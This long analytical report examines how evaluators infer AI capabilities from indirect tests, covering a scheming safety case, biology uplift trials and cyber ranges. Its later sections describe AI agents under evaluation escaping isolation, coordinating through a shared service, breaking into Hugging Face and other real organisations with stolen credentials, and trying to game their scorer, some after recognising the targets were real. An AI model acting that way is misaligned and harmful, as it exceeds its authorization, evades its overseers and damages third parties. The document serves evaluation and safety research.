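Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument relied partly on the model's failures in tests of stealth and of situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use facts about itself and its surroundings. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined how much those failures supported the claim.

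For each claim, they made the comparison behind a likelihood ratio but gave their answers in words such as "moderate" and "weak". They thought numbers would be too subjective, and that the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use.

One assessment found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. Its verdicts on situational awareness followed the same pattern. In both cases, the evidence was weaker for real use because tools, permissions and information that the tests left out might make up for what the model lacked.

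The model failed a test that required it to find an opportunity for sabotage, act on it and hide the traces. A model with excellent stealth should have done better, so the reviewers gave this failure real weight. They gave less weight to a failure on a long strategic task, because a model that was good at stealth but bad at planning would also have failed it. An evaluator who wants a failure to show that a model lacks one skill should therefore choose a task that is easy in every other respect.

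The reviewers also objected to counting the 11 tests of situational awareness as 11 separate pieces of evidence. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish its work without changing a configuration file. The others involved repairing a broken tool or finding information in logs.

Treating similar tests as independent can make a capability seem much less likely than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a model has the capability, and that each independent failure halves the odds. Eleven independent failures would reduce the probability to about 0.005%. If the eleven tests are so similar that they amount to only three independent ones, the probability would be about 1.4%, or about 250 times higher. Repeating the same kind of test helps to rule out a chance slip, so the right figure would be somewhat below 1.4%, but still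 far above 0.005%.

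## Biology: from written tests to laboratory work

In 2025, researchers tested the same generation of AI models on written virology questions and as helpers to beginners in a laboratory. The written questions are a proxy for the laboratory work, so comparing the two results directly tests whether a model's usefulness in the laboratory can be inferred from its written answers.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

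SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Experts wrote its 322 questions, which use images as well as text and cover what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. The test comes above factual questions and below coaching a beginner on the ladder of biology tests that Planned Obsolescence described.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and that an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get about 6% of the four-statement questions right, and 0.1% of the ten-statement ones.

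About three dozen leading virologists each answered part of the test. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The article reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models in spring 2026, about the level of teams of top virologists.

The scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. Suppose every question had five statements, and a person judged each one independently. Someone who judged about 74% of the statements correctly would get 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged about 90% correctly would get 58%. An average expert may therefore judge most of a question's statements correctly and still get no credit.

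The most widely quoted result is that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did better than 94% of the virologists. SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on questions in that person's own specialty, so the result isn't due to asking specialists about unfamiliar viruses. But there were only three dozen virologists, of whom o3 beat about 34. Even if they were a random sample of virologists, the 95% interval for the share that o3 would beat would run from about 82% to 98%, and they probably weren't a random sample, because they were chosen for their standing.

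The percentile also covers only the ability to answer a written question in half an hour or less. The virologists got almost four fifths of the questions wrong but presumably run successful experiments, so a person can evidently be good at laboratory work without a high score. The test does not measure whether a model with a high score can make somebody else good at laboratory work.

### Beginners answering with a model's help

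Zhang and colleagues measured uplift on written and computer-based tasks. Fifty-seven people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on eight sets of problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some used leading models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet.

On the virology test, beginners with only the internet scored 5.1% and those with models scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. Across all eight sets, models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.5 times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

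The comparison with experts relies on few people. Ten participants, with backgrounds in fields such as English and philosophy, answered all the shorter written questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and did longer tasks that involved programming.

On most of the sets, models working alone did better than beginners using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while beginners using models scored 25.3%. Participants would usually have scored higher by copying the best model's answers, so the way they used the models held back their scores.

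Models gave no advantage in one long virology task, where the average was 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that models would otherwise have helped people find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

### The laboratory trial

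Over the same summer, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether models help beginners with physical laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

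The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course in using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory methods. Each task came with a goal but no procedure, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat each task as often as they liked.

All five tasks used harmless materials. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Together, these three stand in for the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who marked the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

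Participants in the model group could use o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists, along with Claude and Gemini models. The developers had switched off the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests, so those filters can't explain a poor result.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The table gives the success rates for each task.

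| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
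| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells comes closest, and it becomes significant if one counts only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% succeeded with models, 62.5% without). People with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average.

Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. Models therefore seem to have helped people start and get further, but they didn't help more people finish the whole sequence within eight weeks.

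### Why the trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, which is a very small number for comparing two groups. If models made no difference, about half of the nine should have used them, and the chance of exactly four is about 24%. If models doubled the success rate, two thirds should have used them, and the chance of exactly four is about 10%. If models multiplied the rate by five, the chance is about 0.7%.

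Relative to no effect, these figures make a doubling about 2.5 times less likely than it was before the trial, and a fivefold uplift over 30 times less likely. An evaluator who thought a doubling quite probable should still take it seriously, but one who expected a fivefold uplift should largely give up that view, at least for these models and conditions.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would complete the sequence. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

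After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more from the data. The model assumes that AI assistance has similar effects on different tasks, so the estimate for a task with few successes also uses results from the others. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants. The researchers estimated that AI assistance multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit.

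That interval runs from a loss of a quarter of the successes to a gain of more than two and a half times. The analysis is also exploratory, because the researchers hadn't planned it in advance, and it generalises to other tasks from only five. (It has the same upper limit as the interval for the core sequence in the table, but this is a coincidence.)

The figure of 1.42 also applies to a single task, so people who quote "1.4 times" as the uplift for making a virus are misapplying it. If models really multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, they would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. The researchers' estimate for the core tasks is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

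The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is far below the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as the smallest of concern. But a claim of safety also needs a threshold set in advance, and Hong and colleagues hadn't set one. If a doubling of beginners' success would already matter, the trial can't show that these models were safe, because its upper limit is above two.

### What the forecasters got wrong

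Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a note published by METR (2026) that the outcome surprised most of them, and that several somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk as a result.

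Their forecast implies an uplift of 2.25 times, which is inside the trial's interval. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that they overestimated how many beginners would succeed than that they overestimated the uplift. Both the success rate and the uplift matter for risk, because a very low success rate is still low after it doubles.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after forecasters saw the study's result and one another's estimates. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift. Their estimate of the risk would therefore rise by much less than the uplift measured in the laboratory, presumably because an attacker has other obstacles to overcome.

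The trial was easier than the real task in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately. But participants couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, and a determined person could do all three. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

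### Other trials

Most other trials have asked people for written work. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. That same year, Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had people with and without models write plans for a biological attack. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, includes a trial with PhD-level biologists. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) instead tested laboratory work, asking ten beginners to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin.

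| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written plans | Small gains, not significant |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Experts, students and beginners | Written plans | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 beginners | Written and computer tasks | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 people at PhD level | Written plans | Average score of 0.64 with models, 0.37 without |
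| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 beginners | Laboratory | Slight gain, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 beginners | Laboratory | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |

The results for written work have become clearer over time, perhaps because models have improved, but the trials differ in too many other ways to prove this. For instance, models refused to help some of Mouton and colleagues' participants, so that trial's result reflects the models' propensity to help as well as their capability. OpenAI avoided much of this problem by using a research version of its model that refused less often.

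Anthropic's trial is the closest to current models, and it found a significant uplift for experts. Their ratio of 1.7 is lower than the one for the beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study, but the experts started from a much higher level. The graders didn't consider even the best plan fully workable. The participants wrote plans but did no experiments, so the trial doesn't show how many would have succeeded in a laboratory.

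The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. That result concerns what the models themselves write. The institute and Anthropic have also run studies in which people do hands-on work, but Hong and colleagues describe the existing studies of this kind as small, short or both.

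All the published laboratory trials with beginners used models from 2025 or earlier. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested experienced people, though models may help them most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that basic university training in biology lets people ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's early trial is consistent with this. Its experts gained 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale and its students gained 0.25, although neither gain was significant.

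### Why the written and laboratory results differ

A common explanation for the gap is that the beginners lacked tacit skill, which is hard to pass on in text. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because they could watch somebody do the work.

The results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, yet more than half of the people without models managed it, and it was the task where models helped most clearly. There was no sign that models helped people assemble DNA, even though that task depends heavily on choosing the right pieces and materials, much of which a beginner could do on a screen.

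Participants who used the models asked for materials sooner than the others, but didn't get the correct ones any sooner. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit skill wasn't the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

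This is the best evidence that the age of the models matters, but accurate advice doesn't guarantee a successful experiment. SecureBio also created the written test whose value the trial put in doubt, so an independent check of the conversations would be useful.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to causing biological harm requires only basic laboratory skills. They also work at SecureBio, and their claim is expert opinion based on their own laboratory experience, not a measurement. Hong and colleagues' results support the claim for growing cells, where beginners did better than expected, but not for the complete sequence, which over 90% of both groups failed to finish.

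Another possibility is that the models could have helped more if the participants had known how to use them. Righetti points out that a trial measures the model's capability together with the participants' skill in using it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Beginners may also not notice that an answer is wrong, and they may leave out important details that the experts who write test questions would include.

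Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is some evidence against the idea that participants simply needed to use the models more, but it is weak because those who were struggling may have asked for more help, and because the quality of questions may matter more than the number.

Low statistical power could also explain part of the gap. Models may have helped modestly, but too few people finished for the trial to detect it. The lead at 21 of 22 steps fits this explanation, though the steps aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

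### What a new trial could find

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results:

| Main explanation | What a new trial should find |
|---|---|
| Beginners lack tacit skill | A better model adds little, while video demonstrations or practice beforehand add more |
| Beginners use models badly | The same model helps more after longer training in its use, or when people know some biology |
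| Too few people finished | The same models show a similar modest uplift, with a narrower interval |
| Older models gave wrong advice | Newer models help more, especially with choosing materials and assembling DNA |

If a trial only replaced the old models with new ones and found a large uplift, researchers couldn't tell whether the advice had improved or people had become better at using models since 2025. To separate the two, they could assign some participants to the 2025 models, some to current ones and some to the internet alone, and give half of each model group more training. Righetti says adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there.

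Getting enough participants would be harder. If 6.6% of people without models complete the core sequence and access to models multiplies that rate by 1.42, a trial would need about 1,600 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If models double the rate, it would need about 350 per group. The first trial had about 75 people per group and cost $1.9 million.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring how far each person gets, not just whether they finish, or by giving people more time so that more of them succeed. Measuring progress is more sensitive, but a person who gets further and still fails hasn't made a virus. Researchers who rely on progress would therefore have to show how often people who reach a late step go on to finish.

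Four leading models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running, so Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the cheaper written tests used in between. Only one large trial has been run so far, and its models had already outscored the experts on the written test, so it can't show how much a model that scores 60% would help a beginner in a laboratory.

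## Computer intrusion: from exercises to real systems

In 2026, AI models working on hacking exercises broke into the systems of real organisations. By accident, this gave evaluators a way to compare what the exercises had led them to expect with what the models did on real systems. Researchers cannot check the biology trials in this way, because that would require a real attempt to make a weapon.

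### Puzzles, simulated networks and real software

The simplest exercise is a capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

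A puzzle tests one skill in isolation, whereas someone attacking a company has to carry out dozens of steps on several machines. Puzzles can therefore hide large differences between models. Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level puzzles, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*

Evaluators test the whole sequence on a *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model must get through. The ranges on which AISI tested Mythos Preview had no human defenders, lacked security software that companies often run, and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. An attacker that sets off alarms can therefore succeed on such a range but fail against a company that monitors its network.

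Tests on real software are harder than puzzles and ranges in one way, because nobody has planted a flaw for the model to find. Anthropic's Firefox work was a test of this kind. ITPro also reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some nearly three decades old. But the evaluator runs the software on their own machine, not inside a working organisation. A model that finds a flaw may still be unable to break into a company that uses the software and reach anything valuable before somebody notices.

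### AISI's 32-step network

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps completed | Runs that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
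| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |

The averages make the first two models look more alike than they are. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over its ten runs, 96 of them in the three runs it finished. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the runs it finished.

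Ten runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for three successes in ten and 31% to 83% for six in ten. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, the newer one would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time.

Better evidence of improvement comes from Cooling Tower, a second range focused on the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. The newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts and also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had warned against reading much into the earlier failure, because the model got stuck in the parts of the range that simulate ordinary office computers. The failure was therefore little evidence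 about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI's forecasts were too low even for its own exercises. In November 2025, it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

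AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. AISI said it couldn't be sure about well-defended systems, and planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. GPT-6 Astra later beat AISI's hardened range, a well-defended simulated company network.

### How models under test reached real organisations

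In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require exploiting a particular software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, separate copies of a model, each with its own task and tools. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Many agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw didn't allow the required attack.

Some agents found a way to leave one another messages through a shared service, and others found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of the production "workers" that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one worker to having administrative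 control over several groups of machines.

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one person from Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

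The damage to Hugging Face's customers was limited. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to concern ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face also reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

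The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. All six involved capture-the-flag exercises in an outside partner's test environment. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

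Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company. The model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it took from that system to get further into the company. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a third organisation's application.

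These are direct observations of models breaking into real organisations, so an evaluator no longer has to infer from a proxy whether any model can do this. The two companies' cases provide different evidence about escaping from a test, because OpenAI's agents had to get through barriers their developer had built to contain them, while Anthropic's models used an internet connection that somebody had left open.

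### How well the targets were defended

Anthropic's models exploited basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords, and neither found nor needed complex flaws. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. These cases fit AISI's category of weakly defended systems, even though one victim was a security company.

Hugging Face's defences are harder to judge. OpenAI writes that the incident showed agents can attack "hardened production environments". The agents did use previously unknown flaws, and Hugging Face, unlike AISI's ranges, had people who detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. But the agents first got access with credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The agents' rapid spread also suggests that the barriers inside Hugging Face's network were weaker than those around it.

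No outsider has settled how well Hugging Face defended itself, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover the extent of the security breach or the quality of anyone's safeguards. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of this. An evaluator can reasonably count Hugging Face as better defended than AISI's ranges, but shouldn't treat it as an example of the best-protected networks, such as those of banks or armed forces.

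OpenAI's own network was a second target, and it was monitored. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, agents overloaded the shared service. OpenAI shut it down, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before agents began getting out again. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

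If defenders at a real organisation see signs of an intrusion but don't act on them, the lack of defenders on a range matters less than one might expect. When an evaluator adds defenders to a range, the result will depend on how quickly they respond, so the report should state their response time along with the success rate.

### How many attempts failed

Most attempts in the Hugging Face intrusion failed. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and wrote that the successful path "was hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*).

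The number of actions does not give a failure rate. Anzenna, a security vendor, points out that 4,914 of them took place before the agents had touched Hugging Face, so at most about 12,700 can have been aimed at the company. Many of those were related, since Hugging Face grouped the whole set into about 6,280 clusters. An action that prepares for a later one is neither a success nor a failure.

AISI's range has no penalty for setting off alarms, which seemed to make it unrealistically easy. At Hugging Face, failed attempts had little consequence for the agents for about two days, though the company used the traces they left to find the intrusion and end it. The missing penalty is a serious flaw in the test when the attacker wants to remain in a network for months, but it matters much less when the attacker can take what they want in an afternoon.

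Anthropic didn't publish how many attempts failed. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this isn't a success rate, because the model probably never encountered a real system in most of those runs. The figure combines how often a model had the opportunity to attack a real system, how often it tried, and how often it succeeded.

The third incident better shows how rarely the model broke into an individual target. When the research model couldn't reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one. That success rate would be of little use to a criminal who wants to get into a particular company, but it would be enough for one who is willing to rob anybody. AISI's range tests attacks on a particular target, since the model has to take over the network it is given. A poor result there is therefore weak evidence about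 whether a model could find and break into a vulnerable target among many.

### Whether the models knew that the targets were real

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models hadn't been explicitly hacking and might not have regarded their work as cheating. A month later, Wijk and colleagues published an investigation that contradicts this. They read the reasoning the agents wrote while working and found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

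Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began still took part. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused. The investigators analysed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 said they joined partly because they were interested in the software that scored their exercise. The agents wanted to make their cheating look legitimate because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers.

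The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' work. They had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. They based their finding that agents knew they were out of bounds on samples of 10 to 30 records. The quotations establish that some agents knew, but it is less certain how many did.

Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 worked out that the company was real but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The internal research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real.

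Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The models faced different targets and clues, so their behavior may be unrelated to the order in which Anthropic developed them.

A model that breaks into a real company's systems shows much the same capability whether or not it believes they are part of an exercise, because the defences are the same either way. Its belief does affect what the intrusion shows about its propensity to attack real targets. Opus 4.7 and many of OpenAI's agents kept going after recognising that a target was real, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model will hold back outside an exercise.

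How often a model does this depends heavily on its instructions and the software around it. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. The results are reassuring about ordinary customer use, but not about someone who steals a model and runs it without those protections.

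### Whether the exercises had predicted the intrusions

AISI's conclusion about weakly defended systems was correct and, if anything, too cautious. It applied to a model that already had access to the victim's network, whereas Anthropic's models started outside and got in by themselves. AISI tested Mythos Preview rather than the three models in these incidents, so this comparison is about leading models of 2026 in general.

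An evaluator who treated completing the 32-step network as the sign of danger would have underestimated the risk. Opus 4.6 never completed it, yet its successor, Opus 4.7, took data from a real company. Breaking into a badly protected application and reading a database is a much smaller job than taking over a whole network. The 32-step exercise is a whole-task proxy for a network takeover, but it is harder than the target task if the concern is any theft of data, so failing it is weak evidence that a model can't steal data. The number of steps a model completes is more informative about that risk than whether it finishes.

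ExploitGym could have misled an evaluator even more. It includes 198 tasks, 22% of the set, that no model has answered correctly in any of OpenAI's tests. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So most of the agents that helped one another towards a real intrusion would have scored zero on their assigned exercise. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have taken those zeros as a sign of limited skill, but many of the tasks may have been impossible.

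Exercises that test one agent at a time also leave out cooperation. Only one of the 700 agents had to find a decisive step and share it with the rest, as with large numbers of human attackers. Ten separate runs on a range would probably miss a step that agents rarely manage. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even with much more time, but they say further experiments are needed to be sure.

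GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model that was both tested on AISI's hardened range, where it never succeeded, and involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. One Sol agent reproduced an attack that another agent had developed and ran commands on a Hugging Face worker, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get broader access. Other Sol agents used stolen credentials to read small parts of private datasets. Sol could evidently use another agent's breakthrough, but there is no sign that it could have taken over the network alone. This agrees with the range result, though it is a single comparison and the two networks differed in many ways.

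The intrusions also fell short of what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents never discovered a general way past the scorer in the period under investigation, although OpenAI writes that they completed their objectives. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped suddenly on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, so nobody knows whether they would have succeeded with more time. On AISI's range, a model earns credit for getting deep into a network, which is a separate achievement from finding what it was looking for.

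Accidental intrusions are better at revealing that exercises underestimated a model than that they overestimated it. Anthropic searched its records for break-ins, and a break-in shows that a model can do at least that much. If other models had tried to enter well-defended companies and failed, their developers would have had less reason to investigate, and the companies might have seen only some unusual traffic. To find out whether a model that beats a range would fail against such a company, evaluators need to run authorised attacks on real systems and record the failures as well as the successes. In April, AISI said it would also track how AI-assisted attacks of this kind perform.

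## Deciding and reporting when the evidence is indirect

After weighing the proxies, refusals and failed tests, an evaluator has a probability that the model can do the target task, often with a wide range around it. Someone must then decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. A precaution is worth its cost when

probability of the capability × harm prevented > cost of the precaution

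The harm prevented is the average harm that the precaution would prevent if the model has the capability. This is less than the damage from a successful attack, because there may be no attack and the precaution may not stop one. Dividing the precaution's cost by the harm prevented gives the break-even probability. The precaution is worth taking if the probability that the model has the capability is higher than this.

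Suppose a filter for a narrow set of biology requests would cost a developer $20 million a year. If the model can guide a novice through building a weapon, there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $400 billion in damage, and the filter would stop half of such attacks. In that case, the filter would prevent an average of $2 billion in damage a year. It breaks even if there is a 1% probability that the model has the capability, so a 5% probability is enough to justify the filter.

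Suppose the same developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model writes more convincing scam emails than the free tools criminals already use. Removing the bulk email feature would cost customers $3 million a year. If the model has this capability, removing the feature would also prevent $4 million of fraud a year. The expected reduction in fraud is therefore $2 million a year, which is less than the cost to customers, so the developer should keep the feature.

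The rule gives the right answer only if the developer counts harm to everybody. If the developer would bear 1% of the damage from an attack and counted only that share, the filter would appear to prevent $1 million in damage a year at a 5% probability, and the developer wouldn't buy it. The developer should also count benefits that its customers and the public would lose.

More testing is worthwhile only if a possible result would change the decision. A failed test would justify dropping the biology filter only if it lowered the probability from 5% to below 1%. A failure as informative as the failed patch test in the browser example would lower it to 0.7%. But if there were a 40% chance that the elicitation was faulty, the probability would fall only to 3.3%, and the filter would still be worth keeping.

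### A result too close to the line

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model had reached the capability threshold for them. That threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one.

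In the model's system card, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below the threshold, from harder rule-in tests, which show that it has crossed it. The results for Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, were mixed:

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
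| First long virology task, five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered at least as well as experts | More than 80% of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, though every participant made critical errors. The 2.53-fold uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was reasonable because an estimate from so few participants is imprecise. If each group had nine people and the ±13 points that Anthropic gives for both averages describe the spread between individuals, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7.

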